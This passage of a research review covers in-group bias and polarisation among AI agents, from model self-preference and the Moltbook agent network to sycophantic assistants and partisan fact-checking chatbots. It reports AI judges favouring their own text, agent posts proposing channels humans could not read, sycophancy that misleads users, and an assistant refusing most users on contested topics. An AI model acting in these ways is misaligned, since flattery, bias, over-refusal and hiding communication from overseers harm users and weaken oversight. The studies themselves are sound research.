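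Working with someone who agrees with you can be sensible, so the researchers also tested a case in which it made a right answer less likely. An agent with a political persona learned how often four sources shared its politics and how well each did on an unrelated pattern task. It then chose which of two sources to ask for help with the pattern task. When the like-minded source was right half the time and the opposed source 80% of the time, the agents still chose the like-minded one in at least 70% of cases. People made the same mistake in an earlier study by Marks and colleagues.

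The agents passed over good evidence on a factual question merely because its source disagreed with them about politics. This is close to the link missing from Caticha and colleagues' tests of one language model. But the agents were playing Democrats and Republicans, so they may have been predicting what a partisan would do, and the models are several generations old.

### Do models favour their own kind?

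The evidence that models prefer things made by machines comes mostly from studies of text. The experiments on labels and shared belief do not test for this preference. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models used as judges give higher ratings to their own writing. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) raises the broader question of whether models might be biased towards their own operation and even their own existence. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *AI–AI bias* that language models favour text written by language models over text by people.

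If every model favours its own writing, AI judges from rival developers will disagree with each other. If models instead favour all AI writing, the judges will tend to agree, and people who write for themselves will be at a disadvantage.

Both preferences could arise without loyalty. A language model assigns high probability to text like its own, and it may rate such text more highly because it is familiar. Some AI-written text may also be better. Attaching false names to the texts can show whether a preference depends on the name or on something in the text, since only a preference based on the text would still follow the true author.

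*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also used false names, in games that agents could win only as a team. Its prompts told agents which model family their partners belonged to, and sometimes this was untrue. The effect on cooperation came from the displayed name rather than the partner's actual model. The paper also describes earlier work in which debating agents weighted their own previous answers differently from their peers' answers, and did so less when the prompt no longer showed whose answer was whose. An operator can reduce this kind of bias by hiding names, but that wouldn't help where a judge responds to style, which remains in the text.

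### Loyalty, imitation or experience

AI models may also favour their own group because people do so in the models' training text. Devitt reports in *AI Mirrors Human Bias* that Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues asked 77 models to complete sentences about "us" and "them". Nearly all the base models, which developers had not yet tuned for conversation, favoured "us", as did some of the tuned ones. When the researchers fine-tuned an older model, GPT-2, on text without such sentences, it showed little of the bias.

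A model may be imitating Tajfel's experiment, since its training text includes descriptions of it. Bose found a clear case of this with another famous experiment, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer before the subject replies. The open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the wrong majority when the prompt presented an ordinary task, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment. The same model often refused to allocate points in the minimal-group task, most often when it had no persona. Favouritism scores that leave out refusals therefore describe only the cases in which the model allocated points.

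AI agents can develop in-group bias without imitating people. *Tabula rasa agents display emergent in-group behavior* describes agents that learned from images and rewards, without any human text. They came to favour a group of one colour because they were more familiar with it and had more rewarding experience with it. Enough good experience with the other group removed the bias, though it took longer to unlearn than to learn. Agents that mostly work with copies of themselves might acquire a similar preference.

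### From favouritism to hostility

If a small bias were an early sign of aggression, provoking the agents should make them aggressive. Chen added rounds in which the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's own group. Favouritism rose in some models and fell in others, with no general trend. In most of the stronger models, 30% to 100% of agents paid to join a neutral third group when given the option.

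Chen's agents reacted more strongly to betrayal by their own side. When two members of its group targeted an agent while the rest went along, the agent usually kept eight or nine of its ten points instead of giving them to the rival group. On nearly every model, it gave almost nothing to the two who had targeted it. The most effective way to restore the agent's attachment to the group was for the rest of the group to reprimand the two publicly, which worked better than an apology or repayment. But on the strong models, the victim stayed hostile to the two individuals, though not to a whole group, and still gave them almost nothing 15 rounds after the betrayal had ended, whichever remedy Chen tried.

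These experiments gave the agents little chance to do anything worse. Chen's agents could withhold points but not attack anyone. Lee's agents could criticise and gossip, but developers tune such models to be polite. Wang and colleagues' agents did take points from outsiders, but in a game with no wider consequences. None of the three studies went on to give biased agents a task in which they could sabotage another group's work.

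Favouritism could still cause conflict even if no agent wishes to harm another. Suppose the agents that assign work in a hospital network slightly prefer partners that run on the same model as they do. Other agents get fewer jobs and so have fewer chances to build a good record, which gives the assigning agents a plausible reason to trust them less. The owners of the disfavoured agents would lose money and could reasonably instruct them to fight for a larger share of the work.

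## Did the first large social network of AI agents divide as human networks do?

In experiments on in-group bias, a researcher chooses the labels, the partners and the number of rounds. On Moltbook, a public website that launched in January 2026, tens of thousands of agents with different owners, models and personas could reply to one another with no researcher in charge. If such agents readily form camps, Moltbook should have shown signs of it. Knowing how people divide online helps us recognise those signs.

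### How people divide online

Researchers who study division in human networks look for clustering by opinion, in which people connect mostly with those who share their views, and check whether people sort themselves into separate communities. They also measure hostility by asking people to rate the other side from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). A network can show one of these signs of division without the others.

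The answer can also depend on which links a researcher counts. *Political Polarization on Twitter* (Conover et al., 2011) analyzed more than 250,000 political tweets from the weeks before the 2010 US midterm elections. People who reposted one another formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning group, with very few links between them. But people who mentioned or replied to one another formed mainly one mixed group, in which opponents often addressed each other.

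Experiments on social media feeds help separate the causes of division. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut what about 23,000 users saw from like-minded sources by roughly a third during the 2020 US election and found no measurable effect on polarisation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) changed how much hostility people saw. For ten days during the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers. Seeing fewer of these posts made people about two points warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them colder by a similar amount.

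The effect is small, and ten days is a short time, but it shows a loop in people, who read hostile posts and then feel more hostile. The same loop could operate among agents only if what an agent reads changes what it does later.

### How agents post on Moltbook

Moltbook copies the design of Reddit, a discussion site divided into communities by topic. Agents post, comment and vote, and people are only supposed to watch. Its creator, Matt Schlicht, opened it on 28 January 2026, according to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*. Screenshots of agents that seemed to be plotting against their owners soon made it famous.

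A person sets up each agent, usually with OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the owner's computer. The owner points the agent to Moltbook's instruction files, confirms ownership with a post on X, and can also write a persona for the agent. A timer then activates the agent at intervals, which Moltbook shortened from a few hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Each time, the agent downloads a checklist from the site and follows it. It reads the feed and may comment or post.

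The resulting population is varied, unlike most simulated ones. But outsiders can't see which model or prompt an agent uses, as Goyal, Pal and colleagues (2026) note in *Social Simulacra in the Wild*. Their data therefore can't show whether agents favoured others that ran on the same model.

Meta confirmed on 10 March 2026 that it had bought Moltbook, which by then claimed about 2.8 million registered agents. In *Form Without Function* (2026), Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues counted only about 120,000 agents that had posted by 9 March, with a peak of 33,790 active on one day in February.

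The site kept running after the sale with a smaller group of regular users. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, counted 202,213 posts from only 3,479 accounts between 19 April and 3 May. The busiest tenth wrote 78% of the posts. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) revised *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* in October to cover more than 4 million posts from about 185,000 active agents. They found several patterns also seen on human sites, such as a few very popular posts and attention that fades with time. These patterns describe how attention spreads and can appear whether or not a population is divided.

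### Did the agents influence one another?

The most direct test comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They analysed 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments from the launch to 8 February. A program called Sentence-BERT turned each post into a list of numbers, so that they could calculate how similar any two posts were in meaning. Whenever an agent commented on another agent's post, they compared that post with the 20 posts the commenter had written before and the 20 it wrote afterwards:

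- influence = average similarity of the later posts to the target − average similarity of the earlier posts to the target

A positive result would mean the commenter had moved towards what it had read. The results centred on zero and looked much the same when Li and colleagues substituted a random post from the same day. Votes had no visible effect either, since agents moved no closer to their own well-received posts than when the researchers shuffled the scores.

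The researchers also tested whether the population was breaking up into tighter clusters by measuring each post's average similarity to the ten most similar posts of that day. This similarity rose during the first three days, as more agents joined, and then stayed level. The site's average content also settled quickly, but individual posts remained very different from one another. By this measure, the agents neither merged into one outlook nor formed ever narrower groups.

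However, this measure is better at detecting changes of subject than changes of opinion. A program of this kind will usually rate "the drug is safe" and "the drug is unsafe" as similar, because they are about the same subject and use almost the same words. An agent could therefore switch sides on a question without appearing to move, and two hostile groups arguing about the same drug could look like one cluster.

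It also covers only agents that wrote at least 20 posts both before and after a comment, all within less than two weeks. These agents were unusually active, and some were probably spam accounts. Three accounts wrote about a quarter of all the comments in the data. If they posted often enough to qualify, they would weigh heavily in the result.

Li and colleagues also looked for leaders around whom camps might form. A few agents stood out on any given day, but they changed from day to day. The researchers then published 45 posts asking the community to name its most influential members or best posts. Only 15 of these requests received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent.

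### Did they sort into communities?

Goyal and colleagues compared five Moltbook communities with the Reddit communities of the same name, using 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit between 27 January and 9 February. The communities covered consciousness, philosophy, technology, trading and personal confessions. On Moltbook, 33.8% of the agents posted in more than one of the five communities, compared with 0.5% of the people on Reddit.

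Part of this difference comes from the size of the two sites. The five communities made up a much larger part of early Moltbook than of Reddit, so an active agent was more likely to appear in two of them. But population size alone does not explain the difference. When Goyal and colleagues took a Reddit sample with as many authors as Moltbook, the share among its most active users was still only about 2.4%.

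The Moltbook communities looked alike because the same agents, including the busiest ones, wrote across them and carried their style from one to the next. Among agents that used only one community, the communities were at least as distinct in topic as Reddit's, so some agents did keep to their subject.

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied the whole site for 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March, covering 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In that time, 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. Posts were spread fairly evenly across almost all topics in 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts to judge, and the chess community discussed many other topics but not chess.

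This is less surprising given that most profiles contained little more than an interest in AI or a wish to help, which hardly points to one community over another. The site's instructions also steered agents toward a single community, "general", by using it in every example of how to post, and 63.4% of all posts ended up there. About two-thirds of the posts in "general" were automated attempts to create cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these agents were probably copying an example, whereas people on Reddit look for a community that interests them.

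The lack of sorting on Moltbook is only weak evidence against the idea that agents naturally seek out others like themselves. In the simulation by Piao and colleagues, agents divided when they chose their contacts based on opinions. Moltbook agents could choose whom to answer, but their checklist mostly directed them to whatever the feed showed.

### Few replies and few arguments

Division among people usually involves repeated contact, either friendly or hostile. Moltbook had little of either. Most of the figures below come from Zerhoudi and colleagues, who took the human figures from earlier research. The last row comes from Goyal and colleagues:

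| Measure | Moltbook | Human sites |
|---|---|---|
| Links in which the other party also replied at some point | 3.3% | 30–60% in online communities |
| Threads in which the original author commented | 8.6% | 30–40% on Reddit |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% on Reddit |
| Authors active in more than one of five matched communities | 33.8% | 0.5% on Reddit |

The first row means that when one agent replied to another, the second also replied to the first in only about one case in 30. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found a higher rate, 19.7%, for the first three and a half days, when the site had about 6,000 active agents. The two figures use the same definition, so mutual exchange may have become rarer as the site grew. However, the 40-day data missed some replies deep inside threads, which would also lower its figure. Both figures are below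 the usual range for people. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Williams and Ferdinand also found far less reciprocity than on Reddit and Bluesky, although almost all active agents became connected within a day.

Zerhoudi and colleagues also used a classifier trained on human debates to judge whether each comment supported, contradicted or rephrased what it replied to. It detected no argumentative link in 64.6% of cases and a contradiction in only 0.01%. The contradiction rate is so low that the classifier may have missed contradictions that agents word differently from people. The researchers also didn't run it on a matching set of human comments, so this rate doesn't measure a difference between agents and people.

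Their analysis of harmful content did find hostility, especially about politics. An automatic labelling method classed 3.1% of all posts and comments as toxic, meaning that they contained insults, harassment or hate, but 35.6% of those about politics. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe political threads as hostile and polarising. However, politics accounted for only 0.3% of the content, and many of the hostile comments had little to do with the post above them. Ten accounts produced about a fifth of everything labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious. This looks more like a few abusive accounts than two sides fighting, although nobody checked whether the insults were aimed at political opponents.

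The shortage of downvotes is also weak evidence of goodwill, because the agents seem to have voted little in either direction. For most of the period, voting was not a step in their checklist, and more than half of posts received no upvotes.

### Clusters of replies are not camps of opinion

One finding seems to point the other way. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped who had replied to whom among 17,417 agents, using data collected on 2 February. They found that the network was more *modular* than chance would produce, which means that it contained groups of agents with many links inside them and relatively few between them. In simple terms:

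- modularity = share of links that fall inside groups − share expected if the same agents had linked at random

Holtz found 14 groups in the early Moltbook network and a modularity of 0.303. Modularity is the share of links that stay inside groups minus the share expected if links were random. If the 14 groups were equal in size, random linking would put about 7% of links inside them, so this score would mean that about 37% of links stayed inside groups and most crossed between them. In a network with two equal groups, the same score would mean that about 80% of links stayed inside.

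A program that searches for groups will find some even in a random network. Hou and Ji therefore compared the real network with versions whose links they had shuffled without changing how many each agent sent or received. The real network was substantially more modular, so its groups can't be explained just by some agents being much busier than others.

But groups in a reply network can easily form without any shared opinion. Suppose twenty agents become active at nine o'clock and all comment on the post at the top of the feed. Half an hour later, a different post is at the top, and twenty other agents comment on that one. The reply network then has two groups with no links between them and a modularity of 0.5. The agents in each group may disagree about the post they answered, and none of them has avoided anyone. Comparing the network with a shuffled version can't separate the effects of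 timing and the feed from a preference for like-minded agents, because shuffling the links removes all of these effects.

Other evidence suggests that much of the grouping came from agents paying attention to the same things. Holtz found that busy agents mostly exchanged replies with much less active ones, in a hub-and-spoke pattern. In Hou and Ji's data, the most popular tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming links. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) compares the site to a broadcast forum, where many agents post in shared spaces but interact only weakly.

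Users can also be divided without their replies showing it. On Twitter in 2010, the map of replies showed one mixed group even though the users were plainly divided, because opponents were arguing with each other. So separate clusters in a reply network are neither necessary nor sufficient for opposing camps. To find camps on Moltbook, researchers would need to classify what many agents said about the same question, then check whether those who agreed were more likely to endorse one another. They would also have to show that agents gave identical content less credit when it came from the other side. None of these studies did both.

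Copied text makes it harder to tell whether the agents divided into camps. In Holtz's data, 34.1% of messages were exact duplicates of others, and seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages. A researcher who counted each copy of an advertisement as a separate opinion would mistake the copies for a large, unified camp.

### Agents against humans

The division between agents and people alarmed the public most. Some posts declared humanity obsolete, and others seemed to propose private channels that humans couldn't read. It is hard to know how many of these posts agents would have written unprompted.

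In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to separate agents that acted on their own from those that people were steering. An agent that follows its timer should post at regular intervals, but a person who tells it to post will disrupt that pattern. By this test, 26.5% of 7,807 agents looked autonomous and 36.8% looked human-steered, with the rest in between. Of six viral phenomena, three began with accounts that posted irregularly, one with an account whose posting pattern was mixed, and two with accounts that had posted too little to classify.

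Ning Li concludes that people overwhelmingly drove the viral stories, but the timing of posts can't prove that. An agent that wakes regularly but only sometimes posts will also have irregular gaps between posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active accounts still running near the end of their study. One of these accounts acted nearly 59,000 times, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which is too fast for a person to have been typing the messages.

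Evidence other than timing also points to human involvement. The news site 404 Media reported that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that studies AI risk, found that several famous screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. Even without interference, the persona an owner gives an agent shapes what it writes. A hostile post could therefore come from the owner, the model's imitation of science fiction or something the agent had read, and readers can't tell which from the post alone.

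The two large studies also disagree about coordinated accounts. Ning Li reports that four accounts wrote 32% of a sample of about 406,000 comments, often within seconds of one another. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that almost every linked X account controlled exactly one agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. Their evidence doesn't rule out bot farms, because one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a description.

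Cha and Kim looked for a more organised form of group feeling in the spring. They used a language model to find posts whose writers spoke for AI agents as a group and made claims about, for example, what agents were owed or how they differed from people. The outsiders in these posts were most often AI companies, regulators and "humans". Among 1,706 posts and other items they coded, these claims were more common in response to legal news (11.9%) than in posts that weren't about news (3.0%).

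Only 26 of 227 authors made any such claims, and five of them made 62% of the claims. One author made 46% of the claims about legal news, and a more cautious statistical analysis could not rule out that the link with legal news was due to chance. The coding was also uncertain, because a second language model confirmed only 19 of 50 posts that the first had counted as strong claims.

Other agents did not rally to these posts either. Posts containing news drew more comments, but making a claim on behalf of agents did not increase the number. Cha and Kim compare the few busy authors to activists who give a movement its language, but they acknowledge that the agents' prompts or training may simply have led them to write this way. At most, the posts show a few agents writing as if they spoke for a camp, without evidence that many others followed them.

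### Why ignoring one another is neither harmony nor polarisation

Two Moltbook agents that disagree about a drug can read each other's posts, leave friendly comments and go on posting the same opinions. With a coupling of zero, neither agent's opinion influences the other's, so they don't come to agree or move further apart. A population of such agents can keep all its original disagreements without becoming more polarised.

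The agents' behaviour is also no evidence for or against distrust, because an agent that ignores everyone treats opponents and allies alike. The self-reinforcing loop can occur only if the listener learns something from each exchange, even if that is only that the speaker is unreliable.

Language models can influence each other, since the frontier models that Yang tested did respond to a neighbour's opinion. But they answered immediately after seeing it, whereas a Moltbook agent might write its next post hours later, on another subject, with no reminder of what it had read. Zerhoudi and colleagues say the agents have no lasting memory between sessions. Li and colleagues say they have some memory, including of agents they had dealt with, but found no shared memory of the community. In either case, the checklist did not tell agents to look up what a neighbour had said the week before, so they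 had little occasion to build grudges.

The results could change with the agents' instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared behaviour before and after six changes to Moltbook's files. When the site limited what new agents could do, their first-day activity fell by 88%. After a later version added an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, posts fell by 48%. Other things changed at the same time, so these figures don't isolate the effect of each instruction, but firm limits and explicit steps seemed to work much better than general advice. Agents given a checklist with steps to record who had contradicted them and consult that record before replying could form a very different network.

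That later version made replying to comments on one's own posts the first priority. In the four days of data that followed, agents were no more likely than before to return to threads they had started. Four days may be too few to see an effect, and a 40-day study can hardly detect a conflict that takes months to develop. Most agents did not stay long enough to take part in one. Of those that had acted at least five times, 92.7% last acted more than two days before the study ended.

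Agents on Moltbook also had little to fight over. They shared no budget, and one agent's post did not prevent another from posting. The main exception was the trade in tokens, where Li and colleagues saw agents come to use the same format for creating tokens in thousands of posts. They take this as a sign that agents can coordinate quickly when rewarded, though owners seeking profit may have instructed many of the agents to do it. Agents that ignored one another in discussions about philosophy might take more notice of a rival for the same money.

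## What happens when people and AI agents share a network?

Moltbook's agents mostly ignored one another, and its design only let people watch. In a *mixed community*, where people and agents both take part, people can reply, remember who contradicted them and care how an argument ends. Agents could bring people together by writing statements that both sides of a dispute accept. They could also join human camps, so that each camp includes both people and agents. Researchers have begun to test both possibilities, mostly in experiments that last minutes or days.

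### A network of people, of agents, and of both

*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of a network arranged in a five-by-five grid. One version had only people, another had only AI agents running on Grok-4-Fast, and the third had equal numbers of each. The researchers chose the question of whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease because it is engaging but not very divisive. At the start, statements answering yes filled the upper half of the grid and statements answering no filled the lower half.

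In each of eight rounds, a participant saw the previous statements from one position in the network and the positions next to it, without learning whether people or agents had written them. The participant picked the statement that this group would most likely agree with, then rewrote it to better reflect the group's views. The new statement replaced the position's previous one, and a different participant took over the position in the next round.

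A language model coded each statement as 1 for yes, −1 for no, or 0 for neutral or mixed. Polarisation was the variance of these codes:

- polarisation = average of (code − average code)²

A grid with 14 yes statements and 11 no statements starts at about 0.99. After eight rounds, the results were:

| Network | Runs | Final polarisation | Correlation between a statement and its neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
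| People only | 1 | 0.45 | 0.13 |
| Agents only | 21 | 0.36 on average | 0.33 on average |
| People and agents | 1 | 0.20 | 0.61 |

All three networks became less polarised, and the mixed one ended the least polarised. Its "no" statements disappeared, leaving only "yes" and neutral ("it depends") ones. Its polarisation score of 0.20 would fit 18 statements of one kind and 7 of the other. The high correlation suggests that the "yes" and neutral statements sat in separate patches of the grid.

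The people-only and mixed networks ran only once each, so chance could have produced their order. The effect size that Gaubert and colleagues report for the agent-only runs implies that chance differences between runs had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which is larger than the gap of 0.25 between the people-only and mixed networks.

The instructions also favoured agreement, because they asked participants for the group's view rather than their own. When the researchers asked agents for their own opinions in 21 further runs, average final polarisation rose from 0.36 to 0.57. They didn't try this instruction with people. No participant stayed long enough to defend an earlier statement or learn to distrust a neighbour. The experiment therefore shows that a mixed group can settle on a shared summary of its views, which is easier than getting opponents to change their minds.

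### Agents in a human discussion

*AI-human hybrid conversations* (Chakraborty, You and Banerjee, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment, meaning the researchers recorded their plan before collecting data. Over four days, 221 students took part in nine online discussions. Some discussions had no AI, some had generic agents, and some had agents with personas based on real Reddit users.

| | No AI | Generic agents | Agents with personas |
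|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who posted but got no reply | 63% | 27% | 21% |
| Replies to other people, per participant | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Participants who posted a second time | 56% | 55% | 58% |
| Similarity between people's posts | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

The agents made it much less likely that a post would go unanswered, but they didn't make people more likely to post again. The generic agents, which mostly asked questions, seem to have replaced some conversation between people, who replied to each other about a quarter less often than in discussions without AI. The agents with personas told stories in the first person, and people kept talking to each other at the usual rate.

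People's posts also covered more topics when agents were present. The students wrote mostly about Friendsgiving and football without AI, but moved on to games, films and other holidays when agents joined. This is surprising because agents by themselves write less varied posts than people do. When Chakraborty and colleagues had agents continue real Reddit threads, the average similarity between comments was 0.54 for generic agents and 0.46 for agents with personas, compared with 0.23 for the people in the original threads.

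Discussions can cover a wider range of subjects without including a wider range of opinions, and the students had little to fight about when discussing Thanksgiving. The study didn't measure polarisation, and each similarity figure is an average over only a few discussions. It did find that between 61% and 66% of participants thought someone in their discussion was an AI, including 61% of those whose discussions had none. If people distrust AI in a heated argument, they may also distrust people they mistake for AI.

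In *Understanding Online Polarization Through Human-Agent Interaction in a Synthetic LLM-Based Social Network*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) chose a more political topic, universal basic income, and placed each of 122 people alone among 30 agents. In the polarised condition, the agents had written emotional, confident posts that hardly acknowledged the other side. In the moderate condition, they had admitted doubts and treated opponents constructively. The researchers also varied whether the feed favoured one side.

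After ten minutes, people in the polarised network rated the debate as more polarised than people in the moderate network did (4.46 against 3.35 on a five-point scale) and more emotional (3.58 against 2.44). They were also more likely to see it as driven by group identity, and they wrote fewer comments (0.28 each against 0.77). Opinions on basic income didn't change significantly in either network.

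The ratings are partly a check that the agents followed their instructions to be hostile. The drop in comments is more informative. If moderate people fall silent in a hostile network, the people who keep posting will be more extreme than the members as a whole, and each side will get a worse impression of the other. Donkers and Ziegler caution that most of their participants held moderate views, and that people already active in polarised debates might react differently. The agents also posted nothing new while a person was present, so no quarrel between a person and an agent could develop.

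### Mediators and stand-ins

Researchers have also used AI to bring people together. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) that AI could do better than human mediators at helping people with different views reach common ground. Gaubert and colleagues describe the AI as doing this while still including dissenting voices. Such a mediator helps a group find what it can jointly endorse, so it suits disputes in which the parties are willing to take part and the main obstacle is agreeing on the wording.

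Later studies had the AI speak for the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports that talking to an AI that portrays the opposing party reduces hostility towards that party. People tend to avoid political opponents because meeting them feels threatening, and talking to a machine feels much less so. If partisans hold exaggerated stereotypes of each other, an accurate portrayal is enough to contradict them. But language models have political leanings of their own, so a model might caricature the party it speaks for and confirm the stereotype. The exaggerated partisan personas that Michailidis and colleagues tested suggest that this can easily happen.

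*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) varied which party a chatbot spoke for and whether it agreed with the user. The chatbot could defy users' expectations by speaking for the other party but agreeing with them, or by speaking for their own party but disagreeing. Just over a quarter of the 1,983 participants didn't recognize whether the chatbot mostly agreed or disagreed with them, so many of them probably weren't surprised as intended.

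Such experiments are becoming easier to run. *Deliberate Lab* (Qian, Tsai and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that lets any number of people and agents talk, vote and negotiate together, with optional AI mediators. In its first year, 88 researchers used it with 9,195 participants. But a mediator or stand-in helps only people who agree to talk to it. Most people encounter AI as an assistant they have chosen, which tries to please them.

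### When an assistant agrees with its user

An assistant is *sycophantic* if it flatters users or favours what they already believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that such an assistant can mislead a perfectly rational user without saying anything false.

Suppose a user is trying to work out a hidden rule. The rule allows either only the even numbers from 1 to 100 or all of them, and the user gives each possibility a probability of 0.5. The user mentions the even-number idea, and the assistant offers five examples that the rule allows, all of them even. If the assistant had drawn them at random from the numbers allowed, each would be twice as likely under the even-number rule (1/50 against 1/100). Five such examples raise the probability of that rule to:

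- 2⁵ / (2⁵ + 1) = 32/33 = 0.97

But if the assistant picked examples to fit the user's idea, it would have offered even numbers under either rule, so the examples are not evidence for either one and the probability should stay at 0.5. The user's arithmetic is correct, but it rests on a wrong assumption about how the assistant chose the examples. Two users with opposite ideas could each become nearly certain in this way.

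In an experiment with a hidden number rule, people who used an ordinary GPT model became 5.4 points more confident on average between the first round and the third. This increase was small compared with the differences between people. Random examples of the true rule worked against this overconfidence because they included numbers that people's own guesses about the rule had excluded.

Bias can also pass back and forth between people and machines. The psychologists Glickman and Sharot described a feedback loop in which a system trained on slightly biased human judgements exaggerated the bias, and people who then worked with the system became more biased. If developers trained the next system on those people's judgements, the loop could continue. Such a loop would give everyone who used the system the same bias. It would push two groups apart only if it ran separately in each, with different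 systems or with one system that adapts to its user.

The largest test so far of whether sycophancy pushes people apart found the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing, sharing money with a stranger and supporting a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then made the decision either alone, after a chat with an ordinary assistant, or after a chat with one instructed to be more sycophantic. The study measured polarisation as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

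The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but it still brought choices closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version removed most of this benefit, but it didn't push people further apart than having no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers for a prediction, and 82.3% expected the ordinary assistant to polarise choices.

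A likely reason is that a biased set of arguments can still include some that a person hasn't considered. If an assistant gives 63% more arguments in favour than against, about 38% of its arguments are still against. A person who had thought only of reasons in favour may learn more from the arguments against than from hearing familiar reasons. Consistent with this, the assistant also made people slightly more accurate on tasks that had a right answer. In the number example, by contrast, the assistant never offered anything that could count against the user's idea.

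The result may not extend to disputes between political camps, because most of the tasks didn't involve group loyalty and each chat was a single conversation about one decision. Conlon and Schwardmann describe a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues on four highly polarised political issues. Standard models had no effect on attitudes, but models instructed to be more or less sycophantic sometimes did. They also describe work on personal quarrels by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in which people who had talked to a sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people who had talked to one designed to avoid sycophancy. That result may matter more for conflict than any change of opinion, because ending a quarrel depends on people being willing to make peace.

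Researchers disagree about whether assistants are becoming more sycophantic. *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?* (Rozado, 2025) simulated 2,400 conversations in which a user objected to the assistant's first answer. Depending on the model, about 10% to over 50% of the follow-up replies contained flattery, and newer models tended to flatter more. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time. They measured how far a model's first reply supported the user, whereas Rozado's informal test counted praise after an objection. Both could be right, since an assistant may say "good point" more often without conceding on the facts.

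### Choosing an assistant by its politics

If assistants differ in their politics, people could sort themselves into camps by choosing the one they like. On X, users can summon the chatbots Grok and Perplexity to check a post. In *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand counted 1,671,841 such requests made in English between February and September 2025. The people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true of Perplexity. When the researchers revealed which chatbot had written a verdict, people's reactions split by party for Grok but not for Perplexity.

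In the conversations that *ShareChat* (2025) collected, Grok cited mainly posts on X, while Perplexity cited Wikipedia most often, followed by Reddit and the US National Institutes of Health. So Republicans and Democrats who want a claim checked may be consulting agents that rely on different sources.

The two groups don't necessarily receive opposite verdicts. In a comparison of 188 posts in *Fact-check?* (2026), Grok-3 agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time. The fact-checkers agreed with one another only 59.3% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably came from hard cases. The news site Hvylya, summarising an essay by the philosopher Dan Williams, reports that Grok's answers have kept converging with those of rival chatbots, although its owner, Elon Musk, has tried to make it less progressive. Grok was also more likely to label Republicans' posts as misinformation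 than Democrats' posts.

A single chatbot can also contradict itself. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from the first days of that war and found inaccurate and conflicting verdicts from Grok. Users who asked Grok about the same event could therefore get different answers. Such errors spread confusion, but they don't sort people into camps unless the answers vary with users' politics.

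Some assistants adjust to their users' politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republican or Democratic voters through its memory and custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other topics. The answers varied with the politics ChatGPT had inferred. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) used scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity, and found that assistants differ greatly in how they respond to it. Claude, for example, refused to answer most users on contested topics. It was more willing to engage with conservatives, but it didn't adapt its position to theirs. Two people with the same assistant can therefore receive different political information without being able to see what the other was told.

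### Do people listen to the other side's assistant?

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) tested how much the choice of assistant matters. They built two fact-checking bots on GPT 5.1. One searched left-leaning news outlets and answered from a left-leaning point of view, and the other did the same with right-leaning outlets and a right-leaning point of view. In the first of two experiments, 412 Americans used both bots. In the second, 293 chose one bot after seeing examples of the outlets each would search.

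People mostly chose along political lines. The left-leaning bot attracted 88.8% of liberals and 75.4% of moderates, and the right-leaning bot attracted 64.2% of conservatives. But when people had to use both, the other side's bot still changed their minds. Participants rated how far they trusted each headline on a five-point scale, before and after talking to a bot:

| What the bot did | Change in trust, both bots used | Change in trust, bot chosen |
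|---|---|---|
| Correctly called a true headline true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| Correctly called a false headline false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| Wrongly called a true headline false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
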